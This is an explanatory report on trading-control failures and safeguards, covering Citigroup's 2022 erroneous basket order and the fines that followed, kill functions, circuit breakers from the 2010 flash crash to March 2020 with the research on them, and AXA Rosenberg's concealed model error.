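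The trader found the error by chance. At 09:07 the trader opened a risk screen to check that a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The screen showed a short position of $800m, concentrated in European shares and growing quickly, instead of the expected long position of $1.075bn. The trader went back to the order-entry system, found the mistake and, "after several attempts", cancelled the order at 09:10:30.

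The runaway selling lasted 13 minutes and 50 seconds, at an average of about $100m a minute. Roughly three and a half of those minutes, and a noticeable part of the damage, came after the trader saw that something was wrong. At an even pace, Citigroup would have sold about $350m of shares in that time. The true figure may be nearer $600m, if the whole $800m on the trader's screen came from the mistaken order. The regulators do not explain why cancelling took several attempts, and neither account of the morning mentions anyone using a firm-wide kill function.

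An index of European shares outside Britain fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the start of the selling. The orders executed on exchanges in 13 countries, and several national indices dropped for a few minutes. Citigroup's orders were very likely the main cause, given how much was sold in so short a time, though the FCA wrote only that the incident "coincided" with these falls.

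Cancelling the order did not undo the sales Citigroup had already made, and the incident cost the bank $48m, about 3.4% of the $1.4bn of shares sold. A loss of roughly this size would be expected if the bank sold while prices were falling and bought the shares back after prices had recovered.

### The block that London did not have

Both regulators concluded that a hard limit on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used such a limit since May 2013, set at $4bn by 2022, but the bank had never extended it to London.

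Citigroup's hard limit in London was $2bn for each stock, so a basket of 349 stocks could in principle reach almost $700bn without breaching it. The bank also had a hard block on orders exceeding 95% of a stock's average daily volume, but only for orders that went straight to the market. Orders sent through the algorithms had a 30% soft limit instead. The FCA found that applying the 95% block to both routes would have cancelled the entire basket.

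Citigroup had weakened another control during the pandemic. This control suspended trading in a stock once the price had moved a set percentage from its level when the order arrived. In March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile, staff raised the percentage from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for the next two years. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders, worth $2.4bn, but it would have suspended more at 5%.

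The bank fixed most of this within two weeks. It cut the limit for each stock to $250m on 5 May and restored the 5% price threshold on 6 May. On 13 May it added a 95% volume block for orders sent to the algorithms and a $4bn limit on baskets.

The new $4bn basket limit would have stopped the $444bn order, but it is still 69 times what the trader meant to sell. It would not have stopped a typing error that produced a $3bn basket. A tighter check would compare the basket with the trade it was supposed to hedge. The client's trade created an exposure of $1.075bn, so any larger hedge was almost certainly a mistake.

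### Earlier warnings and the fines

The PRA had repeatedly criticised Citigroup's trading controls since 2018, and the bank's own audit and compliance staff had also found weaknesses. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares in one company to Citigroup from a competitor. Citigroup needed to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, so that the two trades cancelled out. The exchange rejected both orders because each was worth more than its €20m limit. Staff noticed only that the purchase had been rejected, split it into two smaller orders and sent only one before the closing auction ended. Buying 2 million shares without the matching sale pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7m when the price fell back the next morning.

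In that case the exchange's limit worked as intended, but staff got around it by splitting the order without understanding why it was so large. Traders could also weaken Citigroup's internal limits. Between January 2020 and February 2021, equity derivatives traders changed one maximum-size control 985 times without the approval required by bank policy.

The PRA also criticised Citigroup's algorithm testing, which covered each system separately and did not follow an order through all of them. A test of the whole route might have shown that a basket could become far too large in the order-entry system and still reach the algorithm.

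In May 2024 the FCA fined Citigroup £27.8m and the PRA fined it £33.9m, each after a 30% discount for settling. According to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA, the PRA's fine was its first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The breaches concerned blocks, limits, testing and monitoring, and neither regulator fined the bank for lacking a kill function.

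The German regulator, BaFin, also fined another Citigroup company €12.975m for lacking effective trading limits and controls against erroneous orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). BaFin did not name the incident behind the fine.

The British fines totalled about £62m, more than the bank's trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty was less than 3% of its loss.

### What regulators found afterwards

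In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU to follow up on what ESMA calls the 2022 flash crash in the Nordics. Most firms had such controls, but practices were "often divergent and not always robust", according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025). ESMA published detailed guidance in February 2026.

Much of ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is relevant to Citigroup's pop-up. Firms must have hard blocks that neither traders nor the trading desk can override, and traders may not split an order to get round them. ESMA also recommends soft blocks, which traders should be able to dismiss only by doing something deliberate, such as retyping the order's details. This would have given the Citigroup trader another chance to enter 58 million in the correct box. Staff who monitor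 trading should also be alerted when several soft warnings occur at once.

ESMA also expects firms to apply size limits both to the original order and to the smaller orders made from it, and to check that the smaller orders do not add up to more than the original. Knight's router lacked this last check. ESMA expects firms to review their limits regularly and count how often each one is triggered, which might have shown that Citigroup's 15% threshold was out of date once the pandemic's volatility had passed.

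Firms increasingly use machine learning and generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often without human intervention. ESMA wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their limits. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major, untested change in behaviour. If an outside company supplies the algorithm, the firm must be able to suspend it without that company's consent. Firms should also consider retesting a system after changing the logic of its kill switch.

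The guidance is not binding. It explains what supervisors expect under the existing rules, and national regulators decide how to use it.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) was more positive. It covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. The weaknesses were mostly in how the firms managed these controls. Some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for them, and some compliance staff poorly understood how they worked. Some firms' simulations were unsophisticated or omitted many of the market conditions an algorithm might meet. The regulator asked some firms for attestations, or formal assurances that they will make progress. There were two such firms, according to the FCA's later *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025).

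These findings offer limited reassurance because the FCA relied on firms' self-assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. Citigroup had many controls on paper too, and several worked as designed on the day. A better test would be to send a harmless but obviously wrong order through a copy of the firm's systems, without warning the staff, and time how long they take to cancel it. Neither the FCA nor ESMA published results from such a test.

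After the energy crisis of 2022, the EU amended MiFID II so that exchanges must be able to halt trading in "emergency situations" as well as after large price moves. If an exchange fails to halt a disorderly market, the national regulator must be able to step in. ESMA drafted new circuit breaker rules to accompany the amendment and proposed to keep the relevant requirements of Article 18, which includes the requirement for trading venues to have a kill function. It sent the draft rules to the European Commission for endorsement in April 2025, according to Markets Media's *ESMA delivers rules on single volume cap, SIs, circuit breakers*.

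### Unexecuted orders only

None of these changes extends the kill function beyond unexecuted orders. The 2016 regulation does mention positions in Article 14, on business continuity. A firm must have "alternative arrangements" for managing its outstanding orders and positions if its systems fail, and must be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions. It must review and test these plans every year.

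Article 12 imposes a much stricter duty than Article 14. It requires a firm to be able to cancel its orders immediately, whereas Article 14 requires a plan for the positions but sets no deadline for reducing them. It could hardly set one, because a firm can cancel an order by itself but needs a buyer to sell a share.

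## Trading halts in the United States and China, 2010 to 2020

A kill function stops one firm from trading. If many firms are selling at once, or nobody can tell which one is causing the trouble, an exchange can halt trading for everyone. American exchanges adopted their first market-wide circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% on 19 October 1987.

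A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady partly blamed portfolio insurance, an investment strategy that sells more index futures as share prices fall. Kodres writes in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?* that later research questioned how much this had mattered. The commission's remedy, planned trading halts, nevertheless remained in use. The commission argued that a planned halt was better than "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", a phrase the exchanges quote in the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021).

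Supporters of circuit breakers hope that a halt gives people time to think and buyers time to return. Critics fear that investors who expect a halt will rush to sell before it starts and make the fall worse, a hypothesis economists call the magnet effect. A crash in 2010, a failed Chinese rule in 2016 and four American halts in 2020 provide much of the evidence on both sides.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

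On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices dropped by 5–6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as fast. At its lowest point, the Dow was down about 9% on the day. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) investigated together. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of their report.

Investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and by 2:30 p.m. the Dow had fallen about 2.5%. Buyers were scarce in the E-mini, a heavily traded futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Orders waiting to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6bn early that morning to $2.65bn by the afternoon.

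At 2:32 a mutual fund group started to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1bn, to hedge shares it owned. It used an algorithm set to sell at 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, with no limit on price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes. For an earlier sale of this size, the group had used both human traders and algorithms that took account of price, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

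The algorithm sold so fast because its own sales helped raise the trading volume that set its pace. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute and the algorithm sells 900 in the next. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, buy those contracts and quickly resell them to one another. Volume rises to 20,000, so the algorithm sells 1,800, even though no new investor wants to keep any of them.

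High-frequency traders accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then began to sell them at 2:41. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the market's volume, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

The usual signs of a healthy market were misleading on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. Volume was high, and the spread, the gap between the best buying and selling prices, stayed narrow. But when investigators examined the whole order book, they found that buyers' waiting orders had fallen from about 100,000 contracts at the start of the day to 15,000 at 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. Berman, an SEC adviser who had worked on the investigation, described these findings in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010).

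Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors trading to change their holdings, rather than just to pass contracts on, together sold about 30,000 more contracts than they bought. At roughly $55,000 a contract, the shortfall in demand was about $1.6bn. This was small compared with the value of American shares, but investors with the money to cover it were not buying.

### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) explains that before executing a batch of stop orders, which become active only when the price reaches a set level, the software checked whether the resulting trades would fall outside a permitted range (six index points for the E-mini at the time). If so, it stopped matching orders but still let traders submit, change or cancel them.

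The E-mini's price reached its low for the day just as the pause began. During the five-second pause, selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The mutual fund's algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, and it sold the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, while prices were climbing. The market absorbed these later sales because buyers had come back, so the pause did not work by stopping the seller.

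It is harder to show that the five-second pause brought buyers back. The joint report credited it with giving traders and algorithms time to adjust, and CME Group thought it had arguably worked very well, though CME was assessing its own safeguard. The price drop of more than 5% in under five minutes might have attracted buyers anyway. Five seconds is too short for a person to study the market and decide carefully, so most of the early buyers were presumably programs.

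### Why single shares kept falling

The recovery in futures did not immediately spread to individual shares. Many firms that make markets in shares had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their trading programs when prices moved too far. These pauses took effect at around 2:45, and staff then had to decide whether to restart the programs.

The firms had good reasons to hesitate. They could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real or came from a data fault. Several were hitting limits on positions or losses, and some feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms quoted worse prices, and a significant number left the market completely. Each firm's emergency stop was reasonable, but together the stops removed the buyers that everyone else's sell orders depended on.

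Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods company, was down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman estimated that only $25m of buying was missing at the higher price. The share price then rose by more than 25% within five minutes. Shares in Accenture, a consulting firm, traded at one cent. Market makers had to quote a price at all times, so those who did not want to trade posted stub quotes, which were prices at which they did not expect to trade, such as an offer to buy at a penny. When all the serious buyers left, sell orders executed against these quotes.

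CME Group suspected that poor coordination between exchanges had made the fall in share prices worse. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a share after a sharp move, but orders could go to other exchanges, where the price kept falling. The times fit this explanation for two of CME's three examples. NYSE slowed trading in Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and in Accenture at 2:46:10, and both shares reached their lows more than a minute later. But 3M reached its low almost five minutes before NYSE slowed trading in it. Trading firms also told the investigators that the mechanism had not stopped them from trading. The withdrawal of buyers is the better-supported explanation, because it comes from interviews with the firms that withdrew.

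The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because it required a 10% fall in the Dow, slightly more than the day's fall. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because under the rules of the time that threshold stopped applying at 2:30 p.m. each day, two minutes before the fund started selling.

### Cancelled trades and new limits

After the close, the exchanges and FINRA cancelled every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price 60% or more away from the 2:40 price. They cancelled over 20,000 trades in more than 300 stocks and exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like stocks). These were a small part of the trading in those 20 minutes, when over 98% of shares changed hands within 10% of the 2:40 price. CME cancelled no trades in its index futures.

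The 60% cutoff led to very different outcomes for similar investors. Someone who sold in a panic at 55% below the earlier price had to accept the loss, while one who sold at 65% below got the shares back.

Cancelling trades helps the victims of a crash afterwards, but the possibility of cancellation may also have discouraged buyers who could have stopped this one. Suppose a firm buys a share at $10 that was worth $40 a few minutes earlier, and sells it a minute later at $30. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold a share it doesn't own and must buy another, perhaps at $40. Firms told the investigators that they had considered this risk when deciding whether to keep trading.

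In June 2010 the SEC approved a circuit breaker for individual shares, initially those in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped nationwide for five minutes. This dealt with the coordination problem, since sellers could no longer take their orders to another exchange.

A more refined system, called "limit up, limit down", later replaced it. The exchanges calculate a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes and do not allow trades outside it. If a share has averaged $50 and its band is 5%, nobody can sell it below $47.50. Trading halts only if the quoted price stays at the limit for 15 seconds. A price that drops briefly can therefore recover without a halt, and trades at a penny should not happen.

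Berman warned that such limits treat the symptom and not necessarily the cause. They also take effect only when a price moves far enough, so a program can do great damage without triggering them, as Knight Capital's router did two years later in most of the stocks it traded.

### China's four-day rule

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after a turbulent fall in share prices the year before. The rule was based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. A 5% fall in the index would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall would close the market for the rest of the day.

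Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, recount that on 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and the index then fell to the 7% threshold, which closed the market. The same thing happened on 7 January, and the market closed within 30 minutes of opening. The first halt took up 15 of those minutes, so investors had about 15 minutes to trade. The China Securities Regulatory Commission suspended the rule that evening, and the index rose 2% the next day.

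The thresholds were probably too close together. Once trading resumed after the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points would stop it until the next morning. Anyone who might need to sell that day therefore had a reason to sell at once, and the 15-minute halt, meant to calm investors, also gave them time to realize this.

The United States had made a similar mistake in 1997, when its thresholds were declines of 350 and 550 points in the Dow. On 27 October the index had fallen 350 points, or 4.54%, by 2:36 p.m., and the exchanges halted trading for half an hour. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes, reaching the second threshold and closing the market for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the industry came to believe that the low thresholds, the small gap between them and the prospect of an early close might all have added to the selling.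 The SEC's staff noted that the Dow had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945. In 1998 the exchanges moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%.

None of this proves that China's rule caused the falls of January 2016. Prices had been unstable for months, there was no Chinese market without the rule for comparison, and a 2% rise on one day could have many causes. Guillaumie and colleagues describe the rush to sell only as a potential explanation, but it is plausible, and the American experience of 1997 makes it more plausible.

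In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited China's example in arguing that the first American threshold, by then 7%, should go back up to 10%. The exchanges kept it at 7% and used it for the first time in March 2020.

### Four halts in March 2020

After the flash crash, American exchanges redesigned their rule for market-wide trading halts. It now follows the S&P 500, which covers more companies than the Dow, and measures falls from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% halts trading in all American shares and share options for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% halts it for another 15. Each of these halts can happen only once a day, and neither applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time closes the market for the day.

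As the coronavirus spread in March 2020, the index reached the 7% threshold four times in eight trading days. The prices and times (Eastern Time) below come from the MWCB Working Group.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

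On 16 March the halt started one second after the market opened, before most companies in the index had completed their opening auctions, so it effectively delayed the start of trading by 15 minutes.

A data system received a new index value every second, compared it with the thresholds and sent the signal to halt if the index had reached one, so no official had to decide to stop the market. The New York Stock Exchange also opened a conference call with the other exchanges and the regulators each time a halt looked likely.

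CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff learned of each halt on that call and stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late. Roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts traded in the meantime, and CME let those trades stand. The options exchanges received the signal automatically but still had to cancel about 5,000 trades that arrived after the four halts began.

The SEC asked the exchanges and FINRA to study these events. Their working group concluded that the rule had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, and every company in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Quotes had been more volatile than usual before the halts, but their volatility soon fell to the level of other turbulent days that spring.

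It also reports that many individual shares moved so sharply after trading resumed that they triggered their own five-minute halts. On most of the days, sharp rises triggered more of these halts than sharp falls did, which suggests that buyers did return, at least for a while.

The evidence that the halts calmed the market is weaker than the working group implies. Three of the four came within six minutes of the opening. Prices normally move most then and settle as the morning goes on, so some of the calm would probably have come without a halt. The group also had an interest in the conclusion, because exchanges run the circuit breakers and its outside advisers came from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial, all of which trade or invest in the markets concerned.

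The group did not recommend changing the thresholds, but the exchanges' review led to changes in the rules for futures trading. At the time, E-minis could not fall more than 5% overnight. They reached that limit before the market opened on 9, 12 and 16 March, so their prices could not reflect how much further investors expected the market to fall. In October 2020, CME widened the limit to 7%. It also began to reopen index futures ten minutes into a 15-minute halt, so that investors can see a futures price before share trading resumes.

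The 7% limit still applies overnight, and trading pauses for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, according to CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Even a sharp fall can be well short of the thresholds for halting share trading. On 9 June 2026 the S&P 500 dropped from 7,483 to 7,237 on news from the Middle East, according to CME Group's *Equity index futures tumble amid rising geopolitical concerns* (2026). This 3.3% fall from the day's high was less than half of what a halt requires.

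### How the prospect of a halt can lower prices

A halt might calm the market once it starts and still do harm beforehand. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, and three co-authors built a mathematical model of this possibility. They compared two versions of the same imaginary market, one with a circuit breaker and one without, so that any difference between them must come from the rule. The argument, as explained by Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, has five steps:

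1. During a halt, investors have to keep the shares they hold, whatever news arrives.
2. This is risky, so they want to hold fewer shares when a halt begins than they would in an open market.
3. Somebody has to own the shares, so the price must fall until other investors are willing to take them.
4. Investors can see this coming and start to sell before the halt.
5. The closer the index gets to the threshold, the likelier a halt becomes, and the stronger the pressure to sell.

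A simplified calculation shows how this can bring about the halt that investors fear. Suppose the index closed at 100 yesterday and trading stops at 93. Suppose also that investors would pay 2 points less for shares that they knew they could not sell for a while. Then:

price = value without the rule − (chance of a halt × 2)

| Value without the rule | Chance of a halt | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 97 | 5% | 96.9 |
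| 95 | 30% | 94.4 |
| 94 | 70% | 92.6 |

In the last row, the price falls below 93 and trading stops. Without the rule, the price would have been 94 and the market would have stayed open. Prices also move more near the threshold, where a 1-point fall in value between the last two rows becomes a 1.8-point fall in price. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes the chance of a halt. In a full model, the price and the chance of a halt depend on each other.

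Chen and co-authors then looked for the same pattern in E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, measuring at each moment how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, price volatility rose at an accelerating rate, trading volume increased, and sharp falls became more likely relative to sharp rises.

All of this fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a market already down 6% would probably be volatile whether or not a halt was near. Researchers can use the model to rerun the same day without the circuit breaker, but they can't do this with trading data.

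### Testing for a magnet effect

A better test would compare shares that have a circuit breaker with similar shares that do not. After the flash crash, the SEC happened to make this comparison possible by extending single-stock breakers to different groups of shares at different times. Guillaumie and colleagues summarise a 2016 study by Brogaard and Roshak that used this staggered introduction. The study found no sign that prices sped up towards the threshold. Well-informed traders traded less as a halt approached, because a halt would stop them from using what they knew. Extreme price moves also became rarer and less severe.

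Results differ in other markets. The same review cites research that found prices accelerating towards daily limits in Taiwan and South Korea, and trading activity accelerating as prices neared the limits in India. In Taiwan the effect was clear for rising prices and weak for falling ones, while in India it appeared only for falling prices. Fear of being unable to sell cannot easily explain why prices would accelerate towards an upper limit.

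The MWCB Working Group argued that March 2020 was evidence against a magnet effect from market-wide halts. On all four days when trading was halted, the index fell past 7% after trading resumed but did not reach 13%. On 11 March, it fell 6.07% and then rose without reaching the first threshold. Kodres, of MIT's Golub Center for Finance and Policy, interpreted the same month as evidence for the effect, because prices seemed to fall faster as they approached 7% and the New York Stock Exchange itself had reported that the market stabilised near that level on three of the four days.

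The four halts in March 2020 are not enough to establish whether there is a magnet effect, in which investors rush to sell as the index nears a halt threshold. On three of the days, most of the fall took place overnight or in the first few minutes of trading. 18 March was the only day when the index approached the 7% threshold during normal trading, over about two hours. Most of the working group's evidence is about where prices went after the halts, which is little help in judging whether investors rushed to sell before them.

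The World Federation of Exchanges, which announced its results in *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, ran a more direct test by looking at trading just before each halt. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, which also covers March 2020, examined what happened after halts, as did Guillaumie and colleagues' own research on European exchanges.

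| Study | Halts and sample | Method | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Federation of Exchanges | The four halts of March 2020, in shares just inside and just outside the S&P 500 | Compares trading before and after each halt | Traders held back before the halts. Afterwards returns steadied and selling pressure eased |
| *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* | The same four halts, using trade-by-trade data | Difference-in-differences | Volatility and spreads rose just after reopening, but so did volume, especially purchases of the worst-hit shares |
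| Guillaumie and colleagues | 8,896 halts in 3,360 shares and funds on EU exchanges, April to December 2016 | Compares trading before and after each halt | Volatility was significantly lower afterwards, while spreads widened |

The two studies of March 2020 appear to disagree about volatility, possibly because they describe different moments. Trading could have been volatile for the first few minutes after reopening and calmer after that, which would match the working group's finding that quotes settled quickly.

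Comparing the market before and after a halt can attribute to the halt a calm that would have come anyway, since a halt by definition starts at an extreme moment. The Federation also compared companies inside the index with companies just outside it, but the halts stopped trading in both groups, so this comparison tests the effect of index funds rather than the effect of the halts. Difference-in-differences is meant to isolate a halt's effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one, but an unaffected group is hard to find when every American share stops trading at once.

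The size of the effects is less clear than their direction. The Federation, for example, announced that market conditions had improved "significantly" but gave no figures. This makes it hard to weigh the benefits of a halt against the harms in Chen's model, even if both exist.

The Federation is the exchanges' trade association, and its chief executive presented the results as evidence that American circuit breakers are well designed. Guillaumie and colleagues did their research at ESMA, which writes the EU's guidelines on trading halts, though their paper gives only their own views. Two of the more favourable studies and the working group's report therefore came from organisations that run or supervise halts. This is a reason for caution, but the cleanest evidence against a magnet effect, from Brogaard and Roshak, does not depend on any of them.

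### Why the cases are hard to compare

The halts differed greatly in length and scope. CME's pause in 2010 lasted five seconds and affected a single futures market. China closed its whole stock market for most of a day. The European halts each covered a single share or fund, usually ended with an auction at an unpredictable moment, and happened more than 40 times per trading day in the sample. About half of the European exchanges that Guillaumie and colleagues examined did not publish their thresholds. Investors there would have found it difficult to rush to trade before a limit they did not know, so the lack of panic in Europe is weak evidence of how investors respond to a published national threshold like China's.

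The causes of the falls also differed. Guillaumie and colleagues distinguish price moves caused by new information about what shares are worth from those caused by temporary pressure, such as one large sale. A halt is more useful against temporary pressure, because the price is wrong and buyers can correct it once they notice. In the flash crash, most prices were back to normal within 20 minutes, so the pressure was temporary. In March 2020, investors were learning that much of the economy would close. A halt could give them time to absorb this news but could not change it.

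Chen saw "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" before the March 2020 halts and thought the market would probably have been fine without them. Chen thought regulators should look for direct evidence of disorderly trading and not rely on price alone. The flash crash supports this advice but also shows how hard it would be to follow. Volume and spreads, the obvious measures to monitor, looked healthy while buyers were disappearing. The full order book contained the warning signs, but the SEC took three months to assemble comparable data for shares.

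### Time, and someone to use it

A halt can be useful even if nobody changes their mind about prices. Kodres points out that it gives exchanges time to process the trades they have already received, and gives the clearing house time to check whether its members can still pay and to ask them for more money. This matters because investors have another reason to panic if they start to doubt that their trades will go through.

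A halt can stop a fall only if, when it ends, there are willing buyers who were not already caught up in whatever went wrong. Futures recovered after a five-second halt in 2010 because such buyers existed and could still trade. Shares took longer because the firms that normally bought them had switched off their own systems, at different times and under different rules. Berman compared this to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so nobody can see well. A common halt at least lets everyone stop and restart together.

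It also matters that people trust the halted market to produce a price. Guillaumie and colleagues found that when a share's main European exchange paused trading, other exchanges stayed open but trading there almost stopped. Investors were waiting for the main exchange's auction to establish what the share was worth. They call this a "hidden" circuit breaker. In New York in 2010, some shares instead continued to trade on other exchanges at prices that almost nobody believed.

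The buyers who return must also have enough money. In May 2010 the E-mini market lacked about $1.6bn of demand, and many investors outside it had far more than that. A fund selling most of a country's shares could not count on finding buyers with enough money, however long the halt lasted.

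## Stopping automated portfolios at AXA Rosenberg, the quantitative funds of 2007 and Betterment

An automated system that manages a portfolio can do harm without sending an unusual order. Its mistakes are in its clients' holdings, so they can last for years, and neither a kill switch nor a trading halt removes them. AXA Rosenberg, a fund manager in Orinda, California, used a faulty model for more than two years before an employee found the error. In August 2007, a group of computer-driven funds lost heavily in three days, although nobody had found a fault in their models. On 24 June 2016, Betterment, an online investment adviser, stopped trading for a morning without selling anything.

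### A scaling error at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg used a computer model to choose shares for large investors, largely without human involvement. The SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), a settlement in which the firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes the model's three parts. The alpha model evaluated companies by their earnings and valuation, and the risk model estimated the risk of their shares. The optimizer weighed these results against each other and recommended a portfolio for each client.

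The risk model separated the risks of a single company from "common factor" risks, which affect many companies at once. For example, an oil company's shares may fall because its managers made a bad decision, or because the price of oil has dropped and every oil company is worth less. Owning shares in 20 oil companies protects an investor against a bad decision at one of them, but not against a drop in the price of oil.

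In April 2007 the firm introduced a new risk model, and two programmers wrote the code that linked it to the optimizer. Some parts of the risk model produced results as percentages and others as decimals. The code should have converted the decimals to percentages but didn't, so the optimizer gave common factor risks far too little weight.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a portfolio has a company-specific risk of 20% and a common factor risk of 15%. If the two are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

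- with the correct scale, √(20² + 15²) = 25%;
- with 15% entered as 0.15, √(20² + 0.15²) ≈ 20%.

The total now includes almost no common factor risk. An optimizer that uses the second figure does little to prevent a portfolio from becoming concentrated in one industry.

### Why no limit would have caught it

Nothing in the SEC's findings suggests that the model's orders looked wrong. An order to buy slightly too many bank shares at the market price passes the usual size and price checks and is unlikely to trigger a circuit breaker. Even comparing the orders with the optimizer's recommended portfolio would not have revealed the error, because the recommendation itself was wrong.

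The losses were also spread thinly, at about $217m across 608 of the firm's 1,421 client portfolios, or roughly $357,000 each. The error lasted about 29 months in the American portfolios, so the losses averaged about $7.5m a month, less than Knight Capital lost in a minute.

An alarm based on investment performance would have been very slow. Suppose an error costs a portfolio 1% a year, and that the portfolio's return normally differs from its benchmark by about 4 percentage points a year in either direction. After *T* years, the uncertainty in its average annual result is 4 ÷ √*T*. For the 1% loss to be twice as large as this uncertainty, a common standard for taking a result seriously:

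*T* = (2 × 4 ÷ 1)² = 64 years

An error costing 4% a year would still take four years to reach the same standard, longer than AXA Rosenberg's error lasted. The financial crisis between 2007 and 2009 also made poor returns easy to explain. Even after the firm's researchers found the error, its staff still blamed market volatility when speaking to clients.

The problem was easier to detect from the holdings than from the returns. Clients complained that their portfolios had too much money in certain industries, which a weak control on industry risk would cause. By early 2009 these complaints had led a team in London to start testing the model.

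A simple test in 2007 would probably have revealed the fault. The programmers could have given the optimizer two portfolios that differed only in how heavily they depended on one industry, and checked that it rated the concentrated one as much riskier. The firm ran simulations before introducing the new risk model, but these did not reveal the error, and nobody independent checked the programmers' work.

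### Nine months from discovery to disclosure

In June 2009 an employee comparing the next version of the risk model with the existing one noticed unexpected results and traced them to the missing conversion. The employee wanted to fix the error immediately, but Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder and chairman, refused.

According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011), Rosenberg said the correction should wait for the new risk model and told the staff who knew about the error to keep quiet. When the employee asked whether to inform the global chief investment officer, Rosenberg said no.

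Rosenberg had written the original model and owned or controlled 21% of the group, so he was the person best able to understand the error but also had a strong personal interest in the model's reputation. Outsiders could see poor results but could not easily find the cause, because only Rosenberg and a small circle of trusted staff had full access to the code.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2007 | The error enters the model |
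| Late June 2009 | An employee reports it to Rosenberg |
| Early September 2009 | Staff admit the error to the London team, which was close to finding it |
| 24 September 2009 | The investment committee approves a correction for American portfolios, though some members do not know that it corrects an error |
| Early October 2009 | Rosenberg tells the board he is "not aware of significant" mistakes in the model |
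| Late October to early November 2009 | The firm corrects the other portfolios |
| Late November 2009 | An employee tells the global chief executive |
| 31 March 2010 | The firm tells the SEC, on the day its examiners arrive |
| 15 April 2010 | The firm tells its clients |

A written rule at the firm should have prevented this. Staff had to report any breakdown in risk controls to the chief executive, the chief investment officer or the general counsel if it had cost $25,000 or might cost $100,000. Clients eventually lost more than 2,000 times the larger amount. The rule depended on staff going over the chairman's head, and nobody told the chief executive for five months.

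Clients could have withdrawn their money from the model's control at any time, but they lacked the most important fact for that decision. Many withdrew after the disclosure, and by December 2010 the group managed about $31bn.

AXA Rosenberg agreed to repay the full $217m and to pay a $25m penalty. Barr Rosenberg paid another $2.5m and accepted a ban from the industry. The SEC's *AXA Rosenberg* describes these as the agency's first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model.

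The $217m is an estimate, whereas Knight's loss could be calculated directly from its trades. Consultants estimated how much extra common factor risk each portfolio had carried each month and what that risk had earned or lost. They then assumed that clients would have reinvested the difference. Another reasonable method might have produced a noticeably different total.

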